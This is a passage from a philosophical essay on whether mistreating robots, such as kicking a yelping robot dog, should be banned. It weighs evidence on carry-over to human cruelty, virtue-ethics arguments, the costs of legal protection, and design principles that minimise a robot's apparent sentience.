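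Sweeney cites contrary evidence from a 2021 study of children by Hiniker and colleagues, which suggests that ways of talking that children learn and practise with artificial agents do not generally carry over into their conversations with people. She thinks this could be because children keep the two kinds of conversation separate. That is encouraging for parents who worry that a child who barks orders at a smart speaker will do the same to people. But a way of talking is not much like cruelty. A child could easily learn that a phrase works only on a machine and still become less sensitive to crying by hurting a robot that cries.

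### Video games and cruelty to animals

Violent video games are a closer comparison in some ways. Players hurt characters who scream and bleed, knowing that the characters can't feel it. If hurting things that only seem to suffer made people much more violent, decades of research on games would probably have shown it. Researchers still disagree about whether there is any effect worth worrying about. In 2020 the American Psychological Association said that violent games had a small, reliable link with aggressive behaviour such as yelling and pushing, but that there was too little evidence to link them to actual violence.

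An effect of that size would be enough to support Flattery, who claims only that abusing robots makes people *more likely* to treat others badly. But it would be a weak reason for a criminal law, since nobody proposes to prosecute people for things that make them slightly more likely to yell. Abusing robots could have a bigger effect than playing games because the violence is physical, or a smaller one because few people are likely to spend as many hours doing it. The evidence from games makes a dramatic effect less likely, but it doesn't show how large the effect of abusing robots would be.

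Darling relies more on cruelty to animals. She points to reporting laws in many American states, which reflect that animal abuse and child abuse often occur together. Sweeney replies that this is only a correlation. A man may beat both his dog and his children because he is violent, not because beating the dog made him hurt the children. The reporting laws make sense either way, since an inspector who finds an injured dog has good reason to ask about the children in the house.

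An invented example shows how strong such a correlation can be when neither act causes the other. Suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 people have very little empathy. Half of these 100 abuse robots, and half hurt people. Among the other 900, 2% abuse robots and 2% hurt people. Within each group, people who abuse robots are just as likely to hurt people as those who don't.

Of the 100 people with little empathy, 50 abuse robots, and 25 of those 50 also hurt people. Of the other 900, 18 abuse robots, and 2% of those 18, or less than one person, also hurt people. So the town has 68 robot abusers, and about 25 of them (37%) hurt people. Of the 932 people who don't abuse robots, about 43 (roughly 5%) hurt people, including 25 who have little empathy and about 18 who don't.

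Robot abusers in the town are about eight times as likely as other residents to hurt people. Yet if the town stopped all robot abuse, just as many people would get hurt. A researcher could discover this by looking separately at the 100 people with little empathy, because half of the robot abusers in that group hurt people, and so do half of the others. In real life this is harder, because questionnaires measure empathy only roughly, so some of the misleading correlation would remain.

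There is some evidence that real towns are a bit like the invented one. In the Hexbug experiment, people with less compassion were quicker to bring down the mallet. If they are also more likely to hurt people, robot abuse and violence will be correlated even if abusing robots doesn't make anyone more violent. One participant in the 2025 study wrote that someone who wants to treat a robot poorly "likely also would want to treat people poorly", which is true in the invented town. Another feared a slippery slope from hurting robots to hurting living things, which doesn't exist there.

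Carry-over could still be real, because a town where abusing robots made people crueller could produce exactly the same percentages as the town in the example. To tell the two towns apart, researchers would have to change how people treat robots and measure whether that changes how they treat each other.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups. For two months, the first group would spend twenty minutes a day kicking a robot dog that yelps and limps. The second would kick the same model with its reactions switched off, and the third would look after one that reacts normally. Random assignment would spread people with little empathy fairly evenly across the groups. If the first group came to treat people worse than the second did, the robot's apparent pain would be responsible, not just the kicking.

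The researchers would also have to measure how participants treat people, in a setting that seems unrelated to robots. They might observe how patiently each participant trains a slow new colleague, played by an actor, or ask the participant's family about life at home. The people doing the measuring shouldn't know what each participant had kicked. Repeating the measurements several months later would help distinguish a change in character from a passing bad mood.

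A similar experiment could test bystanders. In *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (2017), groups of participants imagined they had survived a shipwreck and discussed which five of ten items to take on the lifeboat. One member of each group was secretly working for the researchers, and in half of the groups this person was aggressive towards the robot or computer that was helping them. The researchers asked the other members what they thought of this treatment. They could also have watched whether those members became ruder to each other.

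Such experiments would need far more people than the early ones had. Only eight people met the most charming version of iCat, for example. By a standard calculation, an experiment needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation), and about 1,570 per group for an effect half that size.

The bigger obstacle is ethical. If abusing robots does make people crueller, the experiment will make some of its participants crueller. Adults can accept that risk to their own character, but they can't consent on behalf of the partners and children who will suffer for it. The experiment would be even harder to justify with children, although defenders of the argument worry about them most.

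An ethics committee would more readily approve a short experiment than a long one. In the Hexbug study, participants spent a few minutes with a mallet and a toy, and knew that they could stop at any time. But Flattery's argument is about people who *regularly* mistreat robots. If a few minutes had no effect, he could reasonably reply that no effect was expected from so short a time.

One way round this would be to reduce apparent suffering instead of adding to it. A manufacturer could ask buyers of its robot dogs to join a study, then switch off the yelp in half of the dogs, chosen at random. The study wouldn't need to ask anyone to kick a dog, because some owners would mistreat theirs anyway. If suppressing pity is what hardens people, owners of silent dogs should treat their families slightly better than owners of dogs that yelp. But most owners probably never kick their robot dogs, so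 the study might need many thousands of households to find a difference.

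## Whether cruelty to a robot is wrong even if no one is harmed

Nobody knows whether kicking robots makes people treat each other worse, and researchers may never run the experiment that would show it. Some philosophers think kicking a robot can be wrong whether or not it has this effect. They argue that someone who enjoys making a robot seem to suffer shows bad character, or expresses contempt for whatever the robot resembles.

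Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, takes this approach partly because he sees no end to the dispute about effects, which has also divided researchers on violent games and pornography. He also points out that roboticists can't easily give up the claim about effects. People who build robots to teach children, for example, need the children to apply what they learn from a robot in the rest of their lives.

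### What enjoying the yelp shows

Sparrow imagines a robot dog that looks much more real than Spot and can flinch, cower and cry out. Its owner, who bought it for this purpose, beats it with growing rage and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. Sparrow thinks it is hard not to find this reprehensible, although the man has destroyed only his own property.

Sparrow explains the reaction through virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that judges actions by the character they come from. Virtues and vices include what people feel and imagine as well as what they do. Someone who delights in other people's pain is cruel even if he never gets a chance to cause any. Sparrow argues that only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, and that this pleasure is enough to make the act vicious, whatever happens afterwards.

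Sparrow can therefore object even to a hermit who enjoys mistreating robots, which the argument about effects could not do.

The man in the garage is cruel, however, only if he enjoys the robot dog's apparent pain. He might kick it because he wonders how it stays upright, or because he has just tripped over it. In the second case he is bad-tempered, as he would be if he hammered his toaster. Sparrow's argument therefore applies to fewer kicks than Flattery's, but it does apply to the man who feels no reluctance at all, who is hard to condemn on Flattery's argument.

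### Getting used to being obeyed

Dolores is a robot in the television series *Westworld*, in which people pay to abuse humanlike robots. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, argue that such abuse reveals a defect in the abuser's character and makes it worse. They think people should treat social robots with consideration, but they don't think robots have rights or dignity.

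Cappuccio and colleagues have to explain why their argument applies to social robots and not to cars or toasters. They use a theory of recognition, which holds that people's sense of who they are depends partly on how others respond to them. A car obeys its driver, but a social robot also seems to recognise its owner as a person and as its master, and it asks for nothing in return. Anyone can acquire this authority by buying a robot, even someone unfit to have it. Cappuccio and colleagues fear that owners will come to feel entitled to the same deference from everyone. They suggest that robots might corrupt their owners more than slaves corrupted their masters, because a master might at least feel that his slaves were judging him.

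This is a good reason to distinguish the robot dog from the toaster, but it has more to do with being obeyed than with being cruel. An owner who is always polite to his robot butler also gets used to a servant who never objects, and a ban on kicking robots would not prevent this.

Cappuccio and colleagues admit that there is little evidence of this corruption. Their claim that abuse forms a bad character is psychological, like Flattery's, but the two claims aren't quite the same. A man might grow crueller and still treat other people as well as before because he is afraid of the police. Flattery's argument would then give no reason to object to what he does to robots, but a virtue ethicist would say he has become a worse person.

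### Why kindness to a robot might not count

Suppose someone else pats his robot dog every day, takes it for walks, gives it treats and speaks to it gently. Sparrow finds nothing admirable in this. He thinks people can show real vice in how they treat robots but, with rare exceptions, no real virtue, and he offers two explanations for this asymmetry.

People are rightly more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice. There are more ways to be bad than to be good, and a community suffers more from overlooking a vice than from overlooking a virtue. People therefore care more about whether an act succeeds when they give credit than when they blame. They think attempted murder is nearly as bad as murder, even when the attempt is incompetent, but they give little credit for an attempt to help that had no chance of working.

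The other explanation is that virtue requires what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which includes knowing what is good for people and how the world works. Kindness aims at somebody's welfare, and a wise person would know that a robot has none, so patting it isn't kindness. Mistreating a robot is just as futile, but it can still be cruel because cruelty doesn't require wisdom.

Sparrow allows an exception for someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real animal. He also thinks a person who winces when somebody kicks a robot dog may be showing a kind disposition, because the wince may come from concern for dogs.

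The comparison with attempted murder doesn't fit the man in the garage very well. An incompetent murderer believes that his victim can die, but this man knows that the robot dog can't feel, so he isn't trying to cause it pain. If he is vicious, it must be because he enjoys the pretence, and Sparrow does say that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is unethical.

But people can also use a representation lovingly. A widow who kisses her husband's photograph knows it is only a photograph, and nobody would say she lacks practical wisdom. Sparrow finds it difficult to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real dogs, but an old man whose dog has died might pat one to express affection for the dog he lost. He does the robot no good, just as the man in the garage does it no harm, but in both cases we learn something about the person from the act, and it would be odd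 to count only the cruel one.

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, replies to Sparrow that vice requires knowledge too. Someone who sets out to do harm has to know how, and someone who doesn't know he is doing wrong may not be vicious. Coeckelbergh adds that people could practise kindness on robots as pilots practise flying in a simulator. Sparrow can accept most of this. A would-be poisoner needs to know something about poison, but he is still vicious if he buys the wrong bottle. Sparrow doesn't deny that practising on robots might make people kinder, but he denies that the practice is already kindness, just as using a flight simulator is not flying.

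Sparrow gives no credit for patting the robot because the robot can't benefit. Coeckelbergh's better point is that this verdict depends on what the robot is like and what the patting achieves. Virtue ethics was attractive here largely because it seemed to make both questions unnecessary.

### A survey about praise and blame

Wang, Bartneck and colleagues tested whether ordinary people share Sparrow's intuition in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). They wrote 40 short stories about people and robots, at ten levels from very bad behaviour to very good. In one story about very bad behaviour, a man rapes a humanlike robot while it cries. In another, about very good behaviour, a woman runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken-off arm. Each of 146 American adults read four stories from a single level and rated the virtue of the person in each, then how permissible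 and praiseworthy the behaviour was.

Wang and colleagues conclude that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty. The average virtue scores fit this conclusion. People in the worst stories scored about 3.1 out of 10 and people in the best about 7.9, equally far from the midpoint of 5.5.

The researchers partly created that balance by writing and testing stories until they had some at every level. None of the top stories is about patting a robot. In one, a man insists on paying when a faulty robot cashier offers him money, which is honest towards the shop. Some of the bad stories also involve harm to people, such as one where a supervisor ignores robots' safety warnings and a worker gets hurt.

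Another weakness lies in the main test, in which Wang and colleagues plotted the virtue ratings against the permissibility ratings and looked at the shape of the curve. Someone who agreed with Sparrow would presumably give a man who pats his robot a middling score on both scales, and those scores would fall on the same straight line as everyone else's. Answers to the three permissibility questions were also inconsistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.288, where researchers usually want at least 0.7. So the survey shows that people will praise some good behaviour involving robots, but it provides little evidence about Sparrow's example. In any case, he is defending a view about what people *should* admire.

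Darling's proposal doesn't depend on who is right, since a rule against cruelty would not require anyone to take a robot for walks.

### Kant's dog and Maimonides' servant

Coeckelbergh also draws on the example of the dog in Kant's lectures to argue that robots can have "indirect moral standing", which comes from how people relate to them. He says a robot has this standing if others would see a person who mistreated it as bad or dangerous, if somebody is attached to it, if it takes part in a worthwhile joint activity with people, or if its users are in serious doubt about whether it matters morally in its own right.

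The man in the garage isn't attached to his robot dog, does nothing together with it and has no doubts about it. The only remaining reason to call his kick wrong is that other people would think badly of him if they saw it, even if no one does. But then a town that enjoyed robot fights could make the kick acceptable by approving of it. Coeckelbergh accepts that moral views vary, and replies that societies learn from experience, as they have about dogs since Kant's day. But people could learn more about what dogs feel, whereas with a robot that feels nothing they could learn only how their treatment of it affects them.

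Navon (2021), in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, looks for a middle way between treating social robots as mere machines and giving them humanlike status. He worries about humanlike status because people who form relationships with robots may come to avoid real people as "messy", or spend on robots what they should spend on human beings. He bases his approach on the virtue ethics of the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides.

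Maimonides' code of Jewish law allows a master to work a non-Jewish slave harshly, but adds that a pious and wise master will be merciful. This distinction between what the law lets an owner do and what a good owner does is useful for thinking about robots, but the passage is less helpful in explaining why anyone should be merciful to one. Mercy could spare the slave suffering, but a robot dog cannot suffer, so only its owner or somebody else he deals with could gain from mercy to it.

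### What the act expresses

Spitting on a war memorial does no lasting damage, and the dead will never know. Most people would still say it is wrong, because it expresses contempt for the people the memorial honours. Perhaps mistreating a robot can be wrong in the same way. According to *Social Robots and Society*, people's views on whether robots deserve moral consideration depend partly on whether they think robots can have, imitate or represent morally relevant features. If mistreating a robot is wrong because it expresses contempt for someone, the robot only has to represent that person.

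Sparrow gives two examples that fit this argument, although he uses them to support his own argument about character. In one, a man is always polite to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and sometimes beats it. Sparrow suspects that many people will call this racist as well as wrong. In the other, your former partner builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Sparrow thinks this would be wrong even if you never found out. He also doesn't think your distress could be what makes it wrong, because it would be hard to explain why you were so upset if your former partner had done nothing wrong.

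An act can express contempt without coming from a vicious character. A tourist who climbs on a memorial for a funny photograph may only be thoughtless, but the families of the dead can reasonably feel insulted. Conversely, a man who enjoys the yelps of his robot dog may be cruel without expressing contempt for anyone in particular.

It is hard to say whose understanding determines what an act means. If it is the owner's, the man with the two butlers could say, and even believe, that he beats the black one because it is slower and that its colour is a coincidence. On the same view, a man who privately thinks of his toaster as his ex-wife would insult her by smashing it.

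In January 2023 a woman on a night out in Brisbane kicked a robot dog in the head. Some onlookers might see the kick as cruelty to something like a dog, and others might see it as a protest against surveillance. Sparrow (2023), in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, suggests that when governments and companies use robots to spy on and police people, some hostility towards robots in shared spaces "may even be a sign of healthy democracy".

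Coeckelbergh notes that companies try to sell robots as friends and companions, while others insist that they are only machines, and he asks who gets to decide. The company should not, because it has an interest in the answer and could make damage to its product count as an insult just by changing its advertising.

More plausibly, an act's meaning depends on shared conventions and history, as a word's does. A man can't make a racial slur harmless by privately meaning something else by it. Everybody knows that people built the war memorial to honour the dead. The treatment of the black butler recalls a long history in which white people owned and beat black servants. Kicking a robot dog has no such settled meaning yet. The argument from expression is therefore much stronger for a robot that resembles a member of a despised group than for one that resembles a pet.

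The objection that cruelty to a robot expresses contempt is also stronger when the cruelty is public. Spitting on a memorial is partly an attack on the honour that a community pays to its dead, and a man who spits on a model of it in his garage doesn't attack that honour in the same way. He may still express contempt, as someone can by writing slurs in a diary, but then the objection is mostly to his attitude, and so to his character. A robot made to look like a former partner is an exception, because she could reasonably object to such use of her likeness even in private.

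### The actor, the gamer and the engineer

An actor who plays a villain may kick a robot dog on stage every night. A gamer may shoot characters who beg for their lives, and an engineer may shove a robot all day to test its balance. None of them need be cruel, so acts like these don't show a vice by themselves.

Defenders of the virtue argument can accept that damaging a robot is not always vicious. Cappuccio and colleagues excuse a worker who kicks walking prototypes or dismantles old robots, since he has no social relationship with them and his job requires him not to form one. They would also judge a man who attacks sex robots for pleasure differently from one who does so in supervised therapy to overcome violent tendencies. They doubt that any general rule could specify when destroying a robot is vicious, and they regard the lack of such a rule as a strength of their view because real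 motives are complicated.

The gamer is more of a problem for Sparrow, who says that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is unethical. Taken literally, this would condemn anybody who has enjoyed a villain in a film. He could distinguish enjoying the story or the challenge of a game from enjoying the suffering in it. That would excuse most players, who want to win. But some people torment game characters purely for fun and seem decent otherwise. Either they have a vice that rarely shows, or enjoying pretend suffering is weak evidence about someone's character. Kicking a robot dog may be stronger evidence, since the man has to do the kicking himself, but that is a question for psychologists.

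### Bad character and the law

If kicking a robot only reveals that a man is cruel, preventing the kick leaves him just as cruel, and it may hide his cruelty from his wife, who might prefer to know. A virtue ethicist could answer that acting on a vice strengthens it, but Cappuccio and colleagues have little evidence for that claim. She could also say that acting on a cruel wish is worse in itself than having one. That is clearly true when the act hurts somebody, but it is less clear that kicking a robot is worse than imagining it, which nobody wants to ban.

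Liberal states generally let adults be spiteful, greedy or vain as long as they don't harm others. A racist motive may lengthen the sentence for an assault, but the motive alone is not a crime. Governments do try to improve people's characters, for instance through schools, but this supports teaching children to be gentle with robots rather than prosecuting adults who are cruel to them.

Cappuccio and colleagues don't ask for prosecutions either. They say their approach does not aim to censor what adults do with their robots in private, even where it may corrupt the adults. They prefer good examples to prohibitions, and hope to influence designers, employers, teachers and film-makers. They leave open what to do about people who persist in vicious behaviour.

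The law might have more reason to act when someone beats a black robot butler in the street than when a man kicks a robot alone in a garage, because passers-by in the street have to put up with the insult. If the man in the garage enjoys the robot's yelps, he has good reason to be ashamed, and his friends would have good reason to think less of him if they knew. The virtue argument supports these judgments whether or not such kicks lead to violence against people, but on its own it gives the police no reason to intervene. The argument about effects could one day justify stopping him, if researchers found that such kicks do lead to violence against people.

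## Costs to people, and building robots differently

Someone could think a man should be ashamed of enjoying his robot dog's yelps, and still oppose protecting the dog because of what people would lose. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson worked on a humanoid robot in the 1990s that didn't work, and was astonished when colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be wrong to unplug it. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that people who treat robots as persons take time, money and responsibility away from human beings.

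### Robots as servants

The title of Bryson's "Robots Should Be Slaves" is harsher than the paper's argument. She explains that she means "Robots should be servants you own." She thinks dehumanisation is wrong only when it is done to a human, and a robot isn't one. She accepts that people may name and pet their robots, as long as most of the public understands that robots are machines and deserve about as much time and money as their usefulness justifies.

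People have limited time and attention for each other, and a robot is easier company than a person. Its owner can switch it off when he wants to go to bed early, and delete its memory of anything embarrassing he did. Bryson fears that people will settle for robots and see less of their friends. She admits that robot company may benefit some people, since isolated old people are healthier with a dog.

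She also worries that an army could blame its robots for abuses, which would be an even better excuse than blaming low-ranking soldiers. When American soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, it was convenient to blame a few privates as "bad apples", although ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command.

Neither concern is a strong objection to a ban on cruelty. Forbidding a man to kick his robot dog doesn't make the dog responsible for anything, just as animal cruelty laws don't let a cat's owner blame the cat. The ban also takes none of his time, since he can comply by leaving the robot alone.

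But the ban might encourage people to think that robots are persons, which Bryson considers a serious mistake. Defenders can reply that legal protection doesn't lead anyone to think a historic building is a person. Unlike buildings, though, some robots can whimper, and people might take a law modelled on animal cruelty statutes as official confirmation that robots suffer. Calling the protection a "right" would make this more likely.

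Bryson wants manufacturers to back up each robot's memory and mass-produce its body, so that nobody would hesitate to save a human being rather than a robot from a fire. There would then be no point in running into a burning building for a robot's arm, as a woman does in one of Wang and colleagues' stories. These measures would do nothing about the man in the garage, because he hears the same yelp whether or not the dog's memory is backed up.

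### The delivery robot on the ramp

In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, described getting trapped in the road because a Starship Technologies delivery robot was blocking the ramp to the pavement. Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, think that asking whether such robots have a right to use public space is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim".

Some critics object that the debate concentrates on imaginary machines and neglects the people whom real machines harm. Sophia, a humanoid robot with rudimentary abilities, fits the popular picture of an intelligent machine, but people easily forget that a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera is mapping their house. Software that helps to select job applicants or predict crime often repeats old prejudices. Many of the people who label the pictures used to train such software are paid very little.

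This is an objection to how people spend their time, and it would apply to a narrow ban as well as to votes for robots. People could once have made a similar complaint about animals. In 1874 New York had a society to protect animals from cruelty but none to protect children. A mission worker asked Henry Bergh, the founder of the animal society, to help rescue Mary Ellen Wilson, a girl whose foster mother beat her. Bergh's lawyer took the case to court, and it led to the founding of a society for children soon afterwards. One could say that Bergh's work for animals helped children, or that it was a disgrace that animals had a society before children did.

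But the hours Bergh spent on horses spared them real pain, which hours spent on robot dogs can't do. A robot law can be justified only by what it does for people, and the evidence that it would do anything for them is weak. The objection is therefore a good reason for a legislature to deal with blocked ramps first, although it doesn't show that a ban on cruelty would hurt anyone.

Birhane and van Dijk even leave room for such a ban. They compare a robot to the actor who pretended to be in pain in Milgram's obedience experiments. Some participants were badly shaken, and one checked the death notices in the local newspaper because he feared he had killed the man, but nobody had wronged the actor. They argue that nobody can wrong a robot either, and that the only possible victims of its mistreatment are the person who mistreats it and perhaps society at large, which "may have reasons to reject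 such practices". Darling could agree with all this, since her proposal needs only an indirect duty.

Birhane and van Dijk later joined the legal scholar Frank Pasquale to write *Debunking Robot Rights* (2021), a broader attack that calls for limits on machines instead of rights for them. They think the closest parallel to robot rights is corporate rights, which they blame for undermining American elections. Schröder mentions the related fear that companies would use robots with legal personality as shields against liability. If the delivery robot were a legal person with no money, for example, the company could argue that Ackerman should sue the robot instead.

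That is a strong reason not to make robots legal persons, but protecting them from cruelty would leave the company just as liable as before. Dog owners, for example, still have to pay when their dogs bite someone, even though the law forbids them to beat their dogs.

A company could exploit even a narrow ban, however. Suppose the police send a robot dog to film a protest and a protester kicks it. She may already have to pay for the damage. Under a cruelty law she might also face a more serious charge, which wouldn't apply if the same camera were on wheels. A manufacturer could therefore gain extra legal protection for a surveillance machine by giving it four legs and making it whimper. Defenders can rightly answer that kicking a robot in protest isn't cruelty, and neither is shoving one off a ramp. But the police would only have to show the video of the kick, and the protester might then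 have to convince a court of her motive.

### Darling's own list of costs

Darling anticipated several of these problems. The extracts in *Silicon Rights* include her list of the possible drawbacks of legal protection, which begins with the fear that social robots encourage people to stop distinguishing between real and fake. She points out that this problem exists even without a law, but that a law could make it worse by raising the market value of social robots and so speeding their spread.

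People can blur the line between real and fake without protecting anything. In 2010 the mayor of Nanto, Japan, gave a Paro robotic seal a household registry, which is normally a record of a Japanese family's births and marriages. As Schröder recounts, it lists the seal's inventor, Takanori Shibata, as the father and gives a date of birth. This treats the seal as a member of a family but doesn't stop anyone from hitting it. A ban on cruelty could forbid people to hit the seal without treating it as family.

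Darling also worries that companies will exploit people's attachment to their robots. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Replika, a companion chatbot whose makers in 2023 removed its ability to hold erotic conversations. Users were so distressed that the company felt it had to post information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for people whose "relationship" had begun before the change. A company with that much influence over its customers' feelings could easily charge them more.

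A law could increase this influence if it covered neglect as well as cruelty. Suppose a robot dog needs a monthly subscription, and whines and grows weak when its owner stops paying. If the law forbids only cruelty, he can cancel the subscription and put the dog in a cupboard. But animal laws usually forbid neglect too, and a legislature that copied them in full might oblige him to keep paying. Defenders of protection therefore have a good reason to leave neglect out.

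Even a narrow ban interferes with property, because its purpose is to stop owners from doing what they like with their own robots. Sweeney counts the loss of freedom as a harm in itself. She also notes that millions of people, including children, watch boxers hurt each other, so it would be odd to ban violence against robots merely because it is disturbing to see.

Flattery considers the objection that if lawmakers banned everything that makes people more likely to treat others badly, they would presumably have to ban a third drink, and stressful jobs such as policing. He replies that his argument is only about robots that look and act very much like people or animals, and that deciding how much morality to enforce by law is always hard. This limits what his argument would ban, but it doesn't explain why a legislature that permits a third drink should forbid kicking a robot dog, when the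 evidence that drinking makes people treat others badly is much stronger. Defenders of a ban can reply that people would miss drinking far more. Most owners care very little about being free to kick a robot dog, so even a small benefit might justify taking that freedom away.

The other drawbacks Darling lists are that enforcement would be expensive and that a law might discourage research and production. Sweeney is especially concerned about robots like Paro, which can keep people with dementia company where a live pet would be risky. She warns that robot rights could be "an unwelcome regulatory hurdle" in a field that needs innovation.

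A right not to be switched off or reprogrammed would certainly burden people, because care homes and engineers do both all the time. A ban on cruelty would burden them much less. Nurses could still wash a robot seal, store it and throw it away when it broke, and a confused resident who threw it at the wall wouldn't be cruel. Some manufacturers might still make their robots less lifelike to avoid any doubt about whether the law covered them. Darling lists this sort of distortion as a drawback, but it could also be a benefit, because a robot that nobody pities doesn't need a law to protect it.

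### Robots that do not cry out

Flattery noticed that his own argument leads towards building robots differently. The robots that might give people bad habits exist only because people build them. Kant had to work around the moral risk posed by animals because they already existed, but manufacturers can choose not to make a robot dog that yelps.

So he proposes a design principle, "Minimize Sentient Appearance". Designers should make robots that people will deal with seem as unlike sentient beings as possible, unless there are good enough moral reasons not to. He prefers this to legal protection because it would reduce the risk more effectively, and because a law giving rights to robots would be novel and divisive. Anyone who agrees with Susan Leigh Anderson that "any chance" of harm to people justifies protecting robots should apply the same caution before the robots go on sale.

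The British *Principles of robotics*, which Bryson co-wrote, are less demanding. They forbid designers to exploit vulnerable users through deception, and require that a robot's machine nature be transparent. The commentary allows robots to give an impression of intelligence, and acknowledges that robot toys may comfort people who can't keep pets. But owners must be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what the robot really is.

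A robot dog with a glass panel over its circuits could meet the British standard and still yelp when kicked. Flattery argues that meeting the standard isn't enough. Transparency corrects false beliefs, but the man in the garage already knows that his dog is a machine, and on Flattery's account the harm doesn't depend on his being deceived.

Berzuk and colleagues also doubt that information is enough. They argue that social robots trigger responses with deep biological roots, which people may be unable to resist even when they know what they are dealing with. Babies follow a robot's gaze as they would a person's, and adults attribute intentions to a moving stick. Transparency can still help people decide what to do about a robot, even if it can't stop them from pitying it. For example, someone who knows that a robot can close its eyes while it continues to film through a camera somewhere else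 can leave the room.

A designer can apply Flattery's principle to one feature at a time. A robot dog might still trot and wag its tail, but no longer yelp or limp. Its owner would still have a cheerful companion, and he would have less pity to suppress if he kicked it. An owner who bought the dog to enjoy watching it appear to suffer would probably be dissatisfied.

The yelp may be useful, though. A toddler who pulls a robot dog's ears and hears it yelp learns that dogs don't like this. If the robot wags its tail instead, she may try the same thing on a real dog. So it is unclear which version is better for children.

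Bryson suggests something in between. Engineers could program a robot to detect rough treatment, report it and avoid the person responsible until its owner had been told, without making it suffer or, presumably, pretend to. A robot dog that walked away would show a child that roughness has consequences, without crying out in a way that someone might enjoy. This would help less in the case of the man in the garage, because he owns the robot.

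Flattery's principle relies on the same unproven carry-over as his argument for protection, but Hye-young Kim's findings about humanlike machines give it some independent support. If she is right, making robots less humanlike might solve the problem, but a ban on kicking them wouldn't.

### Feelings that fit the machine

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza proposed that designers should build AI systems so that ordinary users react to them in ways that suit the systems' real moral status. Users shouldn't feel that they owe sacrifices to a machine that has no moral status, or mistake a machine that does have it for a mere object.

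Schwitzgebel restated the idea with Jeff Sebo in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025). They distinguish several ways a design can go wrong. It can overshoot, making people care more than the system deserves, or undershoot, making them care less. It can also provoke the wrong kind of emotion, for example if a machine laughed when it was in distress.

For a robot that feels nothing, the policy and Flattery's principle will usually give similar advice, but for different reasons. If researchers proved that kicking yelping robots has no effect on how anyone treats people, Flattery would give no reason to object to the yelp. Schwitzgebel and Sebo could still object, because the yelp invites pity for something that has no pain. If looking after a whimpering robot made children much kinder to each other, Flattery could allow the whimper as a justified exception, but the policy would still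 count it as overshooting.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo recognise that the policy may conflict with users' freedom to choose what they respond to. An adult may want a robot dog that seems to adore him, even though he knows it doesn't, just as people are free to love teddy bears. The policy seems most reasonable when an emotion would lead someone to give up something important for the robot's sake, such as his savings or his safety. Designers have little reason to prevent fondness that involves no such sacrifice.

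Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, made a similar proposal for chatbots in his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He predicted that companies would be able to build "seemingly conscious AI" within two or three years. Such a system would talk fluently, remember its users, claim to have experiences and appear to have goals of its own. He thought there was no evidence that existing systems were conscious, but feared that many people would believe they were and would campaign for their rights, welfare and even citizenship. He wanted companies to leave out the signs of consciousness where they could, and perhaps to build in moments that remind users what they are talking to.

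Larissa Schiavo of Eleos, an organisation that studies the welfare of AI systems, replied in TechCrunch that people can worry about more than one thing at a time. She also thought that being kind to a model takes little effort and can be worthwhile even if the model isn't conscious. Her first point is a fair answer to the view that concern for machines must come at people's expense. Her second is close to Darling's reasons for protecting robots and, like them, needs evidence of how kindness to machines affects people.

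If a system did have feelings, Suleyman's advice would lead people to care about it too little, which Schwitzgebel and Sebo would call undershooting. This objection is serious for anyone who thinks AI systems may be sentient, but it doesn't apply to systems that certainly aren't. Suleyman's argument is also mainly about personhood. Someone could agree with him that chatbots shouldn't be citizens and still want to ban tormenting robot dogs, although Suleyman would presumably prefer manufacturers to make the dogs less convincing.

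### What people in care would lose

Building robots that don't appear to have feelings would not be worthwhile if it deprived lonely or confused people of the comfort they get from a robot. *Flattery* makes an exception for health care for this reason, and Paro is the obvious candidate for that exception.

Wendy Moyle and colleagues tested the robotic seal Paro in a 2017 trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some residents spent time with a working Paro, some with a Paro whose robotic features were switched off, and the rest had their usual care. On video, residents with the working seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those with usual care, although a questionnaire showed no difference in agitation. The only clear advantage of the working seal over the switched-off one was that residents looked at it and talked to it more.

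Much of the comfort may therefore come from having something soft to hold. This weakens the case for an exception but doesn't defeat it, because getting a withdrawn person to talk may be very valuable. Even the switched-off seal had a face and fur, so the trial doesn't show that residents would be as happy with a cushion. The evidence for humanlike robots can be weaker still. Berzuk and colleagues describe a study in which an autistic boy made more eye contact with a small humanoid robot than with his teacher, but the study involved only one child in a session of about 15 minutes.

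Sherry Turkle is uneasy about such comfort even when it works. In the London Review of Books, she describes an old woman whose son has chosen not to see her any more. The woman tries to comfort herself by comforting a Paro, and she feels understood, although the robot seal "understood nothing". Explaining what the seal is does little to help, because the people who stand to gain most from Paro are often those least able to understand that it is a machine. A resident with severe dementia, for example, may be unable to take in the explanation.

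Taking the seal away from her because her feelings don't fit the facts would still be cruel. The greater wrong is that her son doesn't visit, and removing Paro won't make him visit. If the home used the seal as an excuse to employ fewer nurses, Bryson's complaint about care diverted from people would be justified, but the remedy would be to hire more nurses.

The benefits of Paro, a robotic seal, also don't depend on its seeming to suffer. A manufacturer could keep the contented noises it makes when somebody strokes it and leave out any cries of pain. Residents would still have something to hold and talk to, and anyone who hit the seal would not be ignoring a cry of pain.

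## What a law against mistreating artefacts would have to say

In England, the Criminal Damage Act 1971 makes it a crime to destroy or damage property "belonging to another" without a lawful excuse. A man commits this crime if he breaks his neighbour's robot dog, but not if he breaks his own. Damaging his own property is a crime under the Act only if he puts somebody's life at risk, for example by burning down his house while people are asleep in it.

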